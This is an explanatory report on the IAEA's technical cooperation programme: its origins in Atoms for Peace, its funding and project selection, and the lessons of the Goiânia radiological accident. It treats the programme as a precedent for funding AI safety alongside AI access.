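# IAEA technical cooperation as a precedent for pairing AI access with safety capacity

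## The Atoms for Peace bargain and the agency that carries it out

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna, set up in 1957. Its two main jobs are to spread the peaceful uses of nuclear technology and to check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Through its technical cooperation programme it supplies member states, mostly poorer ones, with equipment, training and expert advice. Most of these projects use radiation or radioactive substances in medicine, farming or the study of water, and few concern nuclear power. The programme also helps governments build a regulator, the national body that licenses, inspects and can penalise users of nuclear and radioactive material.

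Countries that receive nuclear technology from the IAEA can therefore also get help controlling it. In this report, pairing means any such link between access to a technology and the capacity to use it safely. The IAEA's founders instead intended to link access to limits on weapons.

### Eisenhower's offer

The agency began as a proposal that US President Dwight Eisenhower made to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953. In *Atoms for Peace*, Eisenhower (1953) proposed that governments with nuclear stockpiles give some of their uranium and fissile material, the kind that can sustain a chain reaction, to a new international body. That body would store the material and release it for peaceful uses. Experts would apply it to agriculture and medicine, and especially to providing electricity in "the power-starved areas of the world".

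The offer also had a military purpose, since material in the bank could not go into bombs. David Fischer explains in *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997) that the plan was to draw down American and Soviet stocks until neither side could launch a knock-out blow. Fischer helped negotiate the agency's founding document, then worked there for more than two decades, and the IAEA published his book, so he is an insider, though a fairly blunt one. He records that this part of the plan came to nothing. The United States pledged 5,000 kg of uranium-235, the Soviet Union 50 kg and the United Kingdom 20 kg. Meanwhile the American arsenal grew from 1,200 warheads in 1952 to 18,700 in 1960.

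Eisenhower asked almost nothing of the countries that would receive the material. He recommended his plan because it could start without a full system of "world-wide inspection and control". *The Evolution of a Nonproliferation Icon* (Davenport, 2022) points out that he did not mention safeguards. He spoke of protecting only the bank, which he said scientists would make almost immune to seizure. He did not mention reactor accidents or national authorities that might prevent them.

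Inspection came in during the negotiations that followed, when diplomats began to worry that a recipient might divert civil nuclear material to military use. Many developing countries disliked the idea because they feared, according to the University of Vienna's *The IAEA's Early History*, a world of atomic "haves" and "have-nots". India spoke for them in the talks, and the Soviet Union took their side against safeguards. *The Soviet Union and the Creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency* lists Moscow's reasons for joining as political influence, scientific contact and a wish to keep the United States from dominating civil nuclear energy worldwide. In October 1956, 81 nations unanimously approved the agency's founding document.

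Critics have doubted both the motives and the logic. A writer on the history site Not Even Past sees a hidden agenda to justify America's growing spending on its weapons complex. Fischer quotes a British observer who wondered in 1966 why the owners of the most terrible weapons in history would spread the industry needed to make them. Fischer answers that the technology was going to spread anyway, and that the United States could only choose whether to attach controls to it. If he is right, the offer gained some control over a process already under way, but it was reckless if withholding the technology could have stopped the spread. Eisenhower plainly thought withholding it would not work, since he told the Assembly that other nations would eventually share the secret.

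### What the Statute provides

Article II of the IAEA Statute, the agency's founding document, gives the agency two tasks. It is to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace ...", and it must ensure, "so far as it is able", that its assistance does not further any military purpose.

Article III authorizes the agency to supply materials, equipment and services, encourage the exchange and training of scientists, and run safeguards. The agency may also set safety standards to protect health, life and property. These standards apply to its own operations and to any operation that uses materials, equipment or information it has provided. They apply to a country's other nuclear activities only if the government asks. A hospital that bought its radiation source on the open market would therefore not be covered unless its government asked.

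Another clause of Article III forbids the agency to attach political, economic, military or other conditions to its help if they are incompatible with the Statute. A safety condition seems compatible, because the Statute itself provides for safety standards, but a demand that a country change its foreign policy would not be.

Article XI describes how a project gets approved:

- A member state sends a request and explains the purpose and extent of the project.
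- The agency may send qualified people to examine it on the spot.
- The Board of Governors, the smaller of the agency's two governing bodies, weighs the request. It considers among other things whether the project is useful and feasible, whether the country has the funds and staff to carry it out, whether the proposed health and safety standards are adequate, and what the "under-developed areas of the world" need.
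- The country signs an agreement in which it promises not to use the help for any military purpose and accepts safeguards on the project.

Under Article XII, the agency may examine the design of a reactor for such projects, require health and safety measures, and send inspectors. If the country breaks the terms and does not correct the fault within a reasonable time, the agency may suspend the help and take back the equipment.

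A safety condition therefore existed formally from the start, but it applied to individual projects rather than to countries. The Board had to review the plans for handling material at a particular site, but Article XI did not require a government to have a radiation law or a regulator. The agency also made little use of the powers it had. The fullest independent history is *Inspectors for Peace* (2022) by Elisabeth Roehrlich, a historian at the University of Vienna who worked in the agency's archives. Rentetzi, Buns and colleagues (2024), who discuss the book with her in *Roundtable Review 15-24*, quote her explanation that binding safety rules proved difficult because governments regarded health and safety as "the domain of the individual member states".

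### What the founders intended

Roehrlich describes the early IAEA, often pictured as a watchdog from the start, as a "development agency" with technical assistance as its "selling point", the main reason states took an interest. Safeguards were rudimentary. The agency hired its first inspector two years after it opened and carried out its first safeguards inspection in 1962. The founders had "neither envisioned, nor explicitly excluded" a role in policing the spread of weapons worldwide, according to a line from the book quoted in Reyes (2024), *Inspectors for Peace by Elisabeth Roehrlich*.

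The technical cooperation programme, which now carries out much of the agency's safety work, grew partly because the agency had little else to do. Fischer, in *Looking back* (1987), counts four tasks that Eisenhower had in mind for the agency: reversing the arms race, distributing scarce nuclear material, safeguarding it, and serving as a clearing-house for secret knowledge. By 1957 the agency had no early prospect of doing any of these. There was a glut of nuclear material, competitive nuclear power was far off, and a UN conference in Geneva had already revealed most of the secrets. The agency partly solved the problem by helping developing countries and promoting medical and industrial uses of radiation. Fischer remarks that the Statute nowhere mentions technical assistance to developing countries, though Article III does cover training and supply.

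Roehrlich goes further and argues that the aid held the system together. To keep states under inspection, she writes, the agency "needs to offer them tangible benefits". The argument is plausible and the long quarrel over safeguards supports it, but it is harder to prove. Akira Kurosaki, one of her reviewers in the roundtable, objects that she never shows whether the agency would have lost its standing had it restricted access to the technology. Roehrlich replies that the question is mostly academic, since the Statute rests on both sharing technology and denying it. She also says she did not set out to measure whether the IAEA prevented any country from getting the bomb. Her book is therefore good evidence of why governments accepted the bargain, but much weaker evidence of whether it worked.

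### Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The bargain took its present form in 1968 with the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (NPT). The treaty entered into force on 5 March 1970, and its parties extended it indefinitely in 1995. It recognises a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if that country had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. All other parties promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and they accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. The nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

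Article IV sets out what the other parties get in return. Its first paragraph protects their "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, as long as they keep their promises about weapons. In the second, all parties undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information". Parties able to do so must also help develop peaceful uses further, especially in countries without nuclear weapons, taking into account the needs of developing areas.

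The wording is broad and includes no sum of money, timetable or named institution, and governments have argued about it ever since. From the 1970s, developing countries formed a bloc inside the IAEA that demanded more access to technology and resisted tighter safeguards, as Toshihiro Higuchi recounts in the same roundtable.

The treaty does not contain the word "safety." A country could meet all its treaty obligations without having anyone to inspect the radiation sources in its hospitals.

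### Safety, security and safeguards

Three similar words cover different dangers, and people outside the field often mix them up.

Safety means preventing accidents and limiting the harm they do. At Chernobyl in 1986, operators running a test withdrew most of the control rods from a reactor with serious design defects, and it exploded.

Security means preventing theft, sabotage and other deliberate misuse, especially by people who do not act for a state. The IAEA helped Bolivia, Ecuador, Paraguay, Peru and Uruguay remove disused radioactive sources, partly so that nobody could use them to build a "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material.

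Safeguards are the inspections and accounting the IAEA uses to try to detect governments diverting nuclear material to weapons. In 1962, for example, it inspected the NORA research reactor in Norway.

A country can do well on one and badly on another. The Soviet Union already had nuclear weapons, so it didn't need safeguards to stop it acquiring them, but its safety record was very poor.

The original bargain concerned safeguards. Safety came into the agency's work slowly, and mostly after accidents. In 1974 the Board decided that the IAEA's new codes for nuclear power plants would be recommendations rather than binding on governments. After a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, Director General Sigvard Eklund proposed international conventions on reporting accidents and on mutual help, but the Board preferred guidelines. France, West Germany, Canada and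 the United Kingdom insisted that national authorities were responsible for safety. Governments adopted the two conventions only after Chernobyl, and a general Convention on Nuclear Safety followed in 1994.

Historians disagree about how much Chernobyl changed the IAEA's role in nuclear safety. Higuchi concludes that it changed little, because few governments would submit their power programmes to the agency's review. Roehrlich argues that the accident did move governments to give the agency a new role, although they still prefer to lead on safety themselves. In both accounts, the agency could do only what its members allowed.

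National regulators also came late, and not only in poor countries. Fischer notes that Three Mile Island hastened the transfer of responsibility for nuclear safety in certain countries from the national nuclear energy agency to an independent authority. Until then, the body in charge of developing nuclear energy had also judged whether it was safe. The IAEA did not begin helping poorer countries build working regulators, step by step, until the mid-1990s, some forty years after Eisenhower's speech.

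### What technical cooperation delivers

The programme's projects are fairly modest. In Albania it installed a linear accelerator, which treats tumours with a beam of radiation, and trained clinical staff intensively to use it. This more than doubled capacity at the country's only public radiotherapy centre. In Honduras it helped set up the first public service for brachytherapy, in which doctors place a radioactive source inside or next to a tumour. It also helped Georgia process and store radioactive waste. These examples come from *Nuclear Technical Cooperation* (Ford, 2018), a speech by Christopher Ford, a US assistant secretary of state. He was speaking for the programme's largest donor and drew on its own records. He listed successes and no failures, so the speech shows what the IAEA supplies but not how well it works.

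Other help is less tangible. A medical physicist may train at a hospital abroad, or an expert may visit for a week or two to advise on a laboratory or a waste store. The agency also helps governments write their laws. Fischer reports that by late 1979 it had offered to help all its members bring its safety codes and guides into domestic legislation.

The Albanian machine shows why the two kinds of help belong together. It needs thick shielding, accurate dosing and staff who notice when something is wrong. Somebody outside the hospital also has to license it, inspect it and be able to order it switched off. Ford counted "standards of nuclear safety and nuclear security", along with safeguards, among the foundations that make sharing possible. Eisenhower had not mentioned such standards for recipient countries.

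### Three forms of pairing

A funder who wants access and safety to arrive together can link them in three ways, and the IAEA has used them all:

- By condition: the country gets the technology only if its safety arrangements are adequate. Article XI contains an early version, and the IAEA later applied a stricter rule to purchases of radioactive sources.
- By order of steps: the country follows a sequence in which certain safety tasks come before certain technical ones. A government that wants a first nuclear power plant, for instance, sets up its regulator before construction starts.
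- By joint funding: one programme pays for both the technology and the capacity to control it, without making either wait for the other.

Each approach has a weakness. A condition gives the funder leverage, but it can keep a cancer-treatment machine from patients because a ministry has not passed a law. An order of steps works only while the country is willing to follow it, and a government in a hurry may go to a supplier that does not insist on it. Joint funding avoids both problems but gives up most of the leverage, so a country can take the equipment and neglect the regulator.

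Artificial intelligence now raises the same choice. The UN Secretary-General has proposed a voluntary Global Fund for AI to build basic AI capacity in developing countries, and its designers will have to decide whether it pays for safety as well as access.

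## How technical cooperation is funded and how projects are chosen

The IAEA's technical cooperation programme funds both cancer-treatment machines and training for radiation inspectors, and the recipient government largely decides between them. In 2024 the programme had 810 active projects and supported 151 countries and territories, 36 of them among the least developed, according to the IAEA's *Annual Report 2024*. Most of the money comes from the Technical Cooperation Fund (TCF), to which member states contribute voluntarily.

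### From request to final report

The basic rules date from 1979, when the Board of Governors approved *The Revised Guiding Principles and General Operating Rules* (IAEA, 1979), known to diplomats as INFCIRC/267. Under these rules, the government concerned defines the "nature, extent and scope" of the help, and the IAEA gives help only to or through governments. Agency staff assist with the request if the government wants them to.

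Suppose a health ministry wants a radiotherapy machine for a provincial hospital. Its plan should fit the Country Programme Framework, in which the country and the IAEA agree on the goals of technical cooperation for several years. The IAEA tries to tie these frameworks to national development plans and also uses them to find project partners. A national liaison officer in the country and a programme management officer in Vienna help the ministry prepare its proposal.

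Projects start in two-year cycles. On 16 February 2026 the IAEA invited members to prepare for the 2028–2029 cycle and gave them until 31 May to submit Programme Notes, which outline the projects they want. It advised each country to use its TCF allocation from the previous cycle as the reference budget for new national projects, allowing for longer projects that are still running. The health ministry therefore competes for a roughly fixed sum with every other public body that wants nuclear help, including any regulator.

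The outline then becomes a full project document, which the IAEA appraises. Under INFCIRC/267, staff must also assess the weapons risk of every request for equipment or experts. Four fields count as sensitive: uranium enrichment, spent fuel reprocessing, heavy water production, and plutonium handling. If a project would make a "substantial contribution" in one of them, which a radiotherapy machine would not, the country needs a safeguards agreement before the IAEA delivers anything.

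Weapons screening has an annex with a list of fields and a procedure, but the same rules cover safety in only one sentence. Under that sentence, the IAEA's safety standards "shall be applied, where relevant" to operations that use the assistance. A footnote refers to a separate document for the standards, but INFCIRC/267 sets no safety test that a country must pass before its project goes to the Board.

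The Board approves funding in November, one year at a time, after a committee on technical assistance reviews the proposals and makes a recommendation. The committee took up the 2026–2027 programme on 17 November 2025. If the next cycle keeps to that calendar, a ministry that submitted its note in May 2026 will get a decision in November 2027 and can start in January 2028, about 19 months after it asked. INFCIRC/267 allows the Board to reserve up to 2.5% of the year's funds for late requests from developing countries, with a ceiling of $25,000 per project.

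Every recipient must first sign an agreement. The standard version is the Revised Supplementary Agreement, which 145 states had signed by November 2024, according to the EU (2024). The agency then buys the machine, sends experts, and arranges training for the hospital's physicists and technicians.

The IAEA's internal evaluators found that projects systematically ran behind schedule, mostly because of procurement (G-77 and China, 2025). The G-77 and China, which represents developing countries at the United Nations and the IAEA, also complains that some member states delay or refuse equipment and deny visas to trainees and experts.

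The Director General may alter a project along the way if its nature and main objective stay the same. He may cancel it if the agency has not committed the money within two years of approval. A completed project closes with a final report on what it delivered.

### Who pays

Every member state has a suggested share of the TCF's annual target. For 2024 the target was €96 million. The United States' share was 25%, or €24 million, and Liberia's was 0.001%, or €960. The supplement to the IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Report for 2024* (2025) defines the rate of attainment as payments to the fund divided by the target for that year:

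€91,174,240 ÷ €96,000,000 = 95.0%

The record looks worse when counted by country instead of by euros. Of 177 member states, 111 paid their share in full or more, 16 paid part of it and 50 paid nothing. But most of the 50 had tiny shares. The shares of all 50 total about €3.7 million, less than 4% of the target, and Spain's is more than half of that. Chile, Iran and New Zealand also paid nothing, while Cameroon paid more than five times what the IAEA suggested. The fund depends on a few large payers, with the United States, China, Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom supplying about 60% of the money.

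The IAEA figures for recent years show a steady fund and unsteady gifts:

| Year | TCF target (€ million) | TCF payments (€ million) | Rate of attainment | New gifts outside the TCF (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 86.2 | 82.2 | 95.4% | 12.3 |
| 2020 | 88.1 | 81.4 | 92.4% | 44.1 |
| 2021 | 89.6 | 85.5 | 95.5% | 23.5 |
| 2022 | 91.1 | 89.0 | 97.7% | 35.6 |
| 2023 | 93.7 | 91.3 | 97.5% | 30.7 |
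| 2024 | 96.0 | 91.2 | 95.0% | 34.1 |

The rate can be misleading before the end of the year, as it was in 2025. By the end of October, TCF payments had reached €70.6 million, or 72.1% of the target, according to AllMind AI's *Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*, a machine-written summary for investors of IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi's speech to the Board on 19 November. The figure is second-hand, but it fits the complaint G-77 and China made two days before the speech about a low rate for 2025. By 31 December the rate had reached 99.6%, higher than in any of the previous ten years, according to G-77 and China (2026). The two percentages imply that roughly €27 million arrived in the last two months. The United States is responsible for a quarter of the target, so one late US payment can account for most of a gap that size.

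Even so, the programme as a whole received less new money in 2025 than in 2024 because gifts fell. A country can pay its full TCF share and still reduce its additional gifts.

These gifts, which the IAEA calls extrabudgetary contributions, made up about 15% of the programme's new resources in 2015 and 25% in 2024. In 2024 the United States gave €15.4 million and Japan €9.3 million, together nearly three-quarters of the total. A smaller part, €1.9 million, came from governments paying towards projects in their own countries.

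Recipients also owe national participation costs, a 5% charge on their national programmes. The IAEA billed €4.3 million for 2024 and received €3.9 million by the end of the year. The poorest countries are largely exempt; for example, Bangladesh, Niger and Rwanda owed nothing.

The target for 2026 is €98 million. The IAEA expected to receive 94% of it, which is the €92.1 million of core project funding in *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025). It also expected €2 million in participation costs and €35 million in gifts, for a total of €129.1 million in 2026 and slightly less in 2027. The Technical Assistance and Cooperation Committee was asked to recommend that the Board approve up to €100.7 million, and AllMind AI's summary puts the number of proposed projects at 452.

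These funds don't cover everything the Board approves. Some projects, or parts of them, enter the programme unfunded and wait until a donor or the country itself pays. Delegates call them "footnote-a/" projects, after the mark beside them in the programme. They came to €69.3 million for 2026 and €57.1 million for 2027. The 2026 amount equals 71% of that year's TCF target, so the fund could reach 100% attainment and still leave much of the approved work unfunded. The attainment rate measures whether members pay the target they agreed on, which they set well below what governments request.

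The G-77 and China conclude that the target should rise. They also object that technical cooperation projects depend on voluntary contributions, while members are obliged to pay for the IAEA's regular budget. In 2026 the regular budget provides €171.4 million for nuclear verification, mainly safeguards, €42.8 million for the agency's own safety and security work, and €31.1 million for managing technical cooperation.

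### What the money buys

The IAEA sorts project spending into seven technical fields. Safety and security seems to stay near the top without being the largest. In June 2025, the IAEA's Director General told the Board that health and nutrition came first in 2024, followed by food and agriculture and then by nuclear knowledge development and management, which left safety and security no higher than fourth. The EU's statement to the Board of Governors (2026) lists safety and security among the largest fields in 2025, along with health and food, and the EU had described it in similar terms in November 2024.

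Besides security, the heading covers nuclear installations, radiation protection, transport, waste and emergency preparedness. A waste store or an emergency drill can therefore count as safety spending even if the country has no working regulator. Some training for regulators may also be counted under knowledge development, so the heading's total is a poor measure of how much the IAEA spends on building regulators.

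Spending in Africa gives a better idea of what governments choose for their own countries. The IAEA spent €42.8 million there in 2024. In national projects, which individual governments request, 71% of the money went on procurement. In regional projects, which several countries share, 79% went on experts, courses, fellowships and meetings. A few large purchases account for part of the difference. Malawi received €5.3 million and Kenya €3.3 million, most of it from gifts and most of it for equipment. Without the four African countries that received the most, equipment still took nearly two-thirds of national spending.

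Safety work requires some equipment, since inspectors need radiation detectors and laboratories. But a regulator consists mainly of trained staff with legal powers, and national projects spend most of their money on other things.

### Letting governments choose

IAEA diplomats call the programme "demand-driven". The obvious argument for letting governments choose projects is that they have to keep them running after the IAEA leaves. Once a machine is installed, the hospital still needs electricity, spare parts and staff, and a ministry that never wanted the project is unlikely to pay for them. Governments also seem readier to spend on projects they have picked. In 2024 Tanzania paid none of its €9,600 TCF share but put €453,000 into its own IAEA projects, and Mali paid none of its €4,800 share but put in €315,000.

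A country's consent matters even more for safety projects than for hospital projects, because an outside agency can deliver a machine to a reluctant country but cannot pass that country's radiation law or give its inspectors the power to close a clinic. A regulator that exists only because the IAEA insisted on it may well stop inspecting when the project money runs out.

Requests come mostly from the people who will use the technology, so safety capacity can easily be left out. A health minister can open a cancer ward and count the patients it treats, but gets little credit for the accidents a good inspectorate prevents. In a country with no regulator, there may be no one in government whose job is to ask for one. The reference budget makes this worse, because money for inspectors has to come out of a sum that other ministries already regard as theirs.

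It is hard to tell how strong this bias is in practice. Safety and security would not rank so high if governments never asked for such projects. But donors and agency staff also push for them, and the spending totals do not show which projects ministers wanted and which they were persuaded to accept.

The G-77 and China defend governments' right to choose projects. They hold that safety and security are entirely the responsibility of each state. They told the Board in June 2026 that nuclear security "should not be a condition or pre-requisite for Technical Cooperation ...". They were milder on safety, saying only that it should not hamper the transfer of technology. They also rejected "any form of conditionality" in technical cooperation as contrary to the Statute and INFCIRC/267. Taken literally, this goes further than either text, since both forbid only conditions incompatible with the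 Statute.

The EU explicitly supports demand-driven choice, and the other large donors do not openly oppose it. But EU members and the European Commission, which contributed more than €26 million in 2025, want the IAEA to set clearer priorities among projects. In 2024 the EU also proposed requiring countries to sign both a Revised Supplementary Agreement and a Country Programme Framework before they could benefit from the programme. Australia is more concerned with who gets the help. *Agenda item 3* (Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, 2026) argues that resources should go mainly to the countries with the greatest development needs, with a broad geographic spread.

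The EU's condition would require governments to plan, but their plans would not have to address safety, so a framework devoted entirely to cancer care and crop breeding would satisfy it.

### Tilting the choice toward safety

Donors can change the mix of projects by earmarking their contributions. Under INFCIRC/267, the agreement with a donor determines which countries are eligible for the project that donor funds, so a donor can choose the recipients as well as the subject. In November 2024 the European Commission announced €7.8 million for the IAEA, part of it for an African project on basic safety standards and radioactive waste.

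But earmarks follow the donor's interests, and donors favour hospitals too. Of the €34.1 million in new gifts in 2024, €11.7 million went to the IAEA's cancer programme. The G-77 and China also warn that gifts are too unpredictable to replace the TCF, and the record supports them. New gifts more than tripled between 2019 and 2020, then fell by almost half the next year. Gifts are therefore a bad way to fund a regulator, which needs the same inspectors year after year.

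Regional projects avoid the competition for funds within each country. The reference budget applies to national projects, so ten countries can send inspectors to a shared course without any of their health ministries having to give up a machine. Regional projects also draw mostly on the TCF, which supplied €11.7 million of the €12.7 million that the IAEA spent on them in Africa in 2024. However, training inspectors does not create posts for them when they return home.

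The IAEA can also check a country's safety arrangements before it buys the equipment. In the mid-1990s it adopted a rule that it would approve purchases of radioactive sources only for countries with adequate safety for the intended use. Governments can still request whatever they like under such a rule, but a health minister who cannot get a radiotherapy source without an inspector has a reason to request the inspector as well.

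## The Goiânia accident and radioactive sources outside control

In September 1987 a radioactive source from an abandoned cancer clinic killed four people in Goiânia, a city of about a million in central Brazil. The country had lost track of the source even though its nuclear authority had licensed it. Specialists call a source that nobody controls an orphan source, whether it was lost, abandoned, stolen or never registered.

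The fullest account is the IAEA's *The Radiological Accident in Goiania* (1988), which came out of an international review that the agency organised with Brazil's nuclear commission, CNEN. It relies mainly on information from experts chosen by the Brazilian government, and CNEN was both the regulator involved and the leader of the clean-up, so the account is more reliable on what happened than on who was to blame.

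### From the clinic to the junkyard

On 17 June 1971 CNEN approved the import of the source for a private clinic, the Instituto Goiano de Radioterapia. The source was part of a teletherapy machine, which treats tumours with a beam of radiation from outside the body. It held 93 grams of caesium chloride, a salt containing radioactive caesium-137, in sealed steel capsules. By September 1987 its activity was 50.9 terabecquerels, or about 51 trillion radioactive decays a second. An hour one metre from the unshielded source would give a dose of about 4.6 gray, slightly more than the lowest of the four fatal doses in Goiânia.

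The clinic stopped working at its old address around the end of 1985. A new partnership moved the cobalt teletherapy machine to new premises, but the caesium machine stayed behind amid a dispute over who owned the clinic's contents. The licence required the clinic to tell CNEN about such changes, but it received no proper notice. Most of the building was then demolished, and vagrants apparently used the derelict treatment rooms.

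Two men heard rumours of valuable equipment there. Between 10 and 13 September 1987 they took the machine apart with simple tools and used a wheelbarrow to bring home the part that held the source. By 13 September both were vomiting. One, whose hand had swollen, sought medical help on 15 September and was told he had an allergic reaction to bad food. The other kept working on the part in his garden. He pierced the capsule with a screwdriver, scooped out some of the contents and, thinking they might be gunpowder, tried to light them.

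On 18 September he sold the pieces to the manager of a junkyard, who noticed that night that the capsule glowed blue. The manager took it into his house, and over the next three days neighbours and relatives came to see it. A friend dug out fragments the size of rice grains, which several families took home. Some people rubbed the powder on their skin like carnival glitter. The manager's brother left fragments on the table during a meal, and his six-year-old daughter handled them while eating with her hands. She died, as did the manager's wife and two employees who had worked on the pieces to extract the lead. The manager survived a higher estimated dose, possibly because he spent more time out of the house.

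### Recognition and response

The manager's wife worked out the cause before any official did. On 28 September she and an employee put the remains of the source in a bag and took it by bus to the city's public health office, where she told a doctor that it was "killing her family". The doctor left the bag on his desk for a while, then moved it to a chair in the courtyard. Another doctor, at the Tropical Diseases Hospital, where several patients had similar symptoms, had begun to suspect radiation.

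A medical physicist visiting the city heard about the two doctors' suspicions. The next morning he borrowed a radiation meter from a government office that prospected for uranium. The needle went to full scale whichever way he pointed the meter, so he assumed it was broken and went back for another. He reached the health office just in time to dissuade the fire brigade from throwing the source into a river.

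CNEN's emergency co-ordinator heard about the accident by telephone that afternoon, 16 days after the men had removed the source, and arrived from Rio de Janeiro shortly after midnight. Local officials had already evacuated the worst areas they knew of and were checking people at the Olympic stadium. By 3 October the main contaminated sites were under control.

Monitoring teams screened about 112,000 people and found contamination on or inside 249 of them. Twenty people needed hospital treatment. Doctors gave patients Prussian Blue, a compound that helps the body excrete caesium. Clean-up crews worked until March 1988, demolishing seven houses and removing topsoil.

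The clean-up left 3,500 cubic metres of radioactive waste, more than 275 lorry loads. According to *Goiania's Legacy*, from the International Radiation Protection Association, the waste must stay isolated for 300 years. The IAEA attributes the large volume directly to the very strict clean-up limits that officials adopted under political and public pressure. In the emergency phase, these limits were about a tenth of the lowest internationally recommended levels.

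Technical cooperation had helped prepare Brazil for the emergency. An earlier IAEA programme had led to new laboratories and staff training. One of the first doctors CNEN sent had completed three months of study on radiation accidents as an IAEA fellow only months before. This training helped once somebody had recognised the accident, but it could not help CNEN discover that it had lost track of a machine.

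### What failed

The simplest explanation is that nobody kept track of the source. Before licensing a new clinic, CNEN required qualified staff, examined the plans and inspected the finished building. The federal health ministry was responsible for later inspections of medical facilities, and it passed this job to the states in 1976. The IAEA notes that how well they did it "varied between States". CNEN therefore depended on the clinic to report any change. For about 21 months it received no proper report, and it had no routine that would have made the lack of one suspicious.

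The experts who reviewed the accident suggested a cheap remedy in which the holder of a strong source would send the regulator a machine-readable postcard each time it checked the source. A missing card would prompt an inquiry. If cards had been due every six months, three would have been missing by the time the two men entered the clinic. The experts nevertheless thought Brazil had an appropriate regulatory system and put the main responsibility on the licence holders. Their view of the regulatory system seems generous, since the state's inspections either did not take place or failed to alert anyone that most of the clinic had gone.

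A second explanation is that CNEN both promoted nuclear technology and regulated it. One of its institutes produced most of Brazil's medical isotopes and carried out some inspections in the south. The general case for separating these jobs is strong, because a body that promotes a technology has a reason to be lenient with the people who use it.

But there is little evidence that this conflict of interest caused the loss in Goiânia. Health authorities were responsible for the missing inspections, and they did not have CNEN's task of promoting nuclear technology. An independent regulator that relied on the same notices would have known no more than CNEN did. CNEN did not mention its dual role in its list of 13 lessons, though few regulators would have. At most, CNEN's focus on reactors may have led it to pay too little attention to hospitals. Its main emergency plan was for the Angra nuclear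 power plant, and its other arrangements assumed accidents smaller than the one in Goiânia.

The third explanation, that nobody on the spot could recognise the hazard, explains the deaths better than it explains the loss of the source. One of the two men first sought medical help three days before the sale on 18 September, and all four people who died came into contact with the caesium after the sale. If the person who examined his swollen hand had suspected radiation, officials might have found the source before it reached the junkyard. Brazil's main experts were more than 900 km away, in São Paulo and Rio de Janeiro. The IAEA recommended better education for health workers and warning marks that ordinary people would understand.

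The caesium chloride also made the accident worse because it dissolves and crumbles easily and its glow attracted people. The IAEA's experts thought that without those properties, the accident might have resembled one in Ciudad Juárez, Mexico, in 1983, when a cobalt source caused little contamination and no deaths.

Better tracking could therefore have prevented the accident, and faster recognition of it could have saved lives. Separating the regulator was worth doing for other reasons, but that alone would not have led anyone to the machine.

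### Brazil separates its regulator

Brazil took almost 38 years to separate the regulation of nuclear energy from its promotion. Its energy ministry defended the old arrangement in *Contextualização Autoridade Nacional de Segurança Nuclear* (Câmara dos Deputados, 2023), which calls a combined promoter and regulator the world's model until 1994. This is overstated, because some countries had moved safety to independent authorities after Three Mile Island. The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, which Brazil brought into its law in 1998, requires an effective separation between the two functions. According to *Energia Nuclear Necessidade de Agencia Reguladora* (2023), by the Rio de Janeiro electricity research group GESEL, both the IAEA and Brazil's federal audit court pressed for the change.

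Congress finally split CNEN in *Lei nº 14.222, de 15 de outubro de 2021* (Diário Oficial da União, 2021). The law created a National Nuclear Safety Authority (ANSN) with administrative and financial autonomy but no increase in spending. Under a 2022 decree, ANSN could start work only once its president was appointed, and the government left the post empty.

In *Acórdão nº 240/2024* (2024), the Tribunal de Contas da União, Brazil's federal audit court, recalled Goiânia, pointed out that CNEN was still both promoting and regulating, and warned that further inaction could count as gross error if a large accident occurred. It also listed four incidents since the law's publication that ANSN could have handled with its new powers to fine and confiscate. In one, two capsules of caesium-137 disappeared in Nazareno, Minas Gerais, in June 2023.

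ANSN began work on 29 August 2025, when the official gazette published the appointment of its first president, Facure. In *Aspectos Gerais do Licenciamento de Complexo Mínero-industrial de Santa Quitéria*, he describes the authority as functional from that date. It is too early to tell whether ANSN tracks hospital sources better than CNEN did.

### Lost sources elsewhere

Goiânia was unusual for the spread of its contamination, but other countries had already had fatal accidents with lost sources. The IAEA counted 59 deaths in radiation accidents worldwide from 1945 to 1987, excluding patients harmed by their own treatment. Forty of the dead were workers, 29 of them at Chernobyl. The other 19 were members of the public, 17 of whom died because someone had lost a source or removed it from its machine: eight in Morocco, four in Mexico City, four in Goiânia and one in Algeria. The remaining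 two died in an accident with a seed irradiator in China. The IAEA Bulletin (2006) listed Georgia, Ghana and Thailand among the other countries that had suffered serious radiological incidents.

A recent case in Liberia began much as Goiânia did but ended far better. In 2024 an IAEA team removed a caesium-137 source from a storm drain at JFK hospital in Monrovia. The team thought the source came from a disused brachytherapy machine that had probably been left in the hospital's scrap metal store, which had since become a maintenance room. The team secured the source within 24 hours, according to allAfrica's *IAEA Chief Visits Liberia, Pledges Support for Cancer Care, Farming, Clean Water*. In July 2025 Grossi promised equipment and training for a new radiotherapy centre at the hospital.

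The IAEA records such events in its Incident and Trafficking Database, which began as a record of smuggling and now covers any radioactive material outside regulatory control. From 1993 to 2025 it recorded 4,626 incidents, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). Of these, 359 (nearly 8%) probably involved trafficking or malicious use, about 68% probably did not, and the intent behind the rest is unclear. Most of the incidents without criminal intent involved unauthorised disposal or shipment, or the discovery of uncontrolled sources, some of them in scrap metal.

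Nuclear Engineering International reports 730 thefts or attempted thefts, almost 55% of them during transport. The thieves' motives are often unknown, but the men in Goiânia wanted scrap, and a guard watching for terrorists might not have been looking for them.

The yearly totals are harder to interpret. Governments reported 147 incidents for 2024, of which IAEA (2025) classed three as probably related to trafficking or malicious use. The total rose to 236 for 2025 because of late reports of older incidents, according to the American Nuclear Society's *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). Reporting is voluntary, and only 34 of the 145 participating states reported anything in 2025.

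A country also has to notice a loss before it can report one. The Goiânia machine stood abandoned for 21 months without CNEN knowing, so this kind of database would not have shown the loss. A country that hires inspectors and installs detectors may therefore report more incidents while becoming safer. The figures show that sources still go missing regularly, but they can't be used to rank countries by how well they control their sources.

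### Equipment that outlasts its owner

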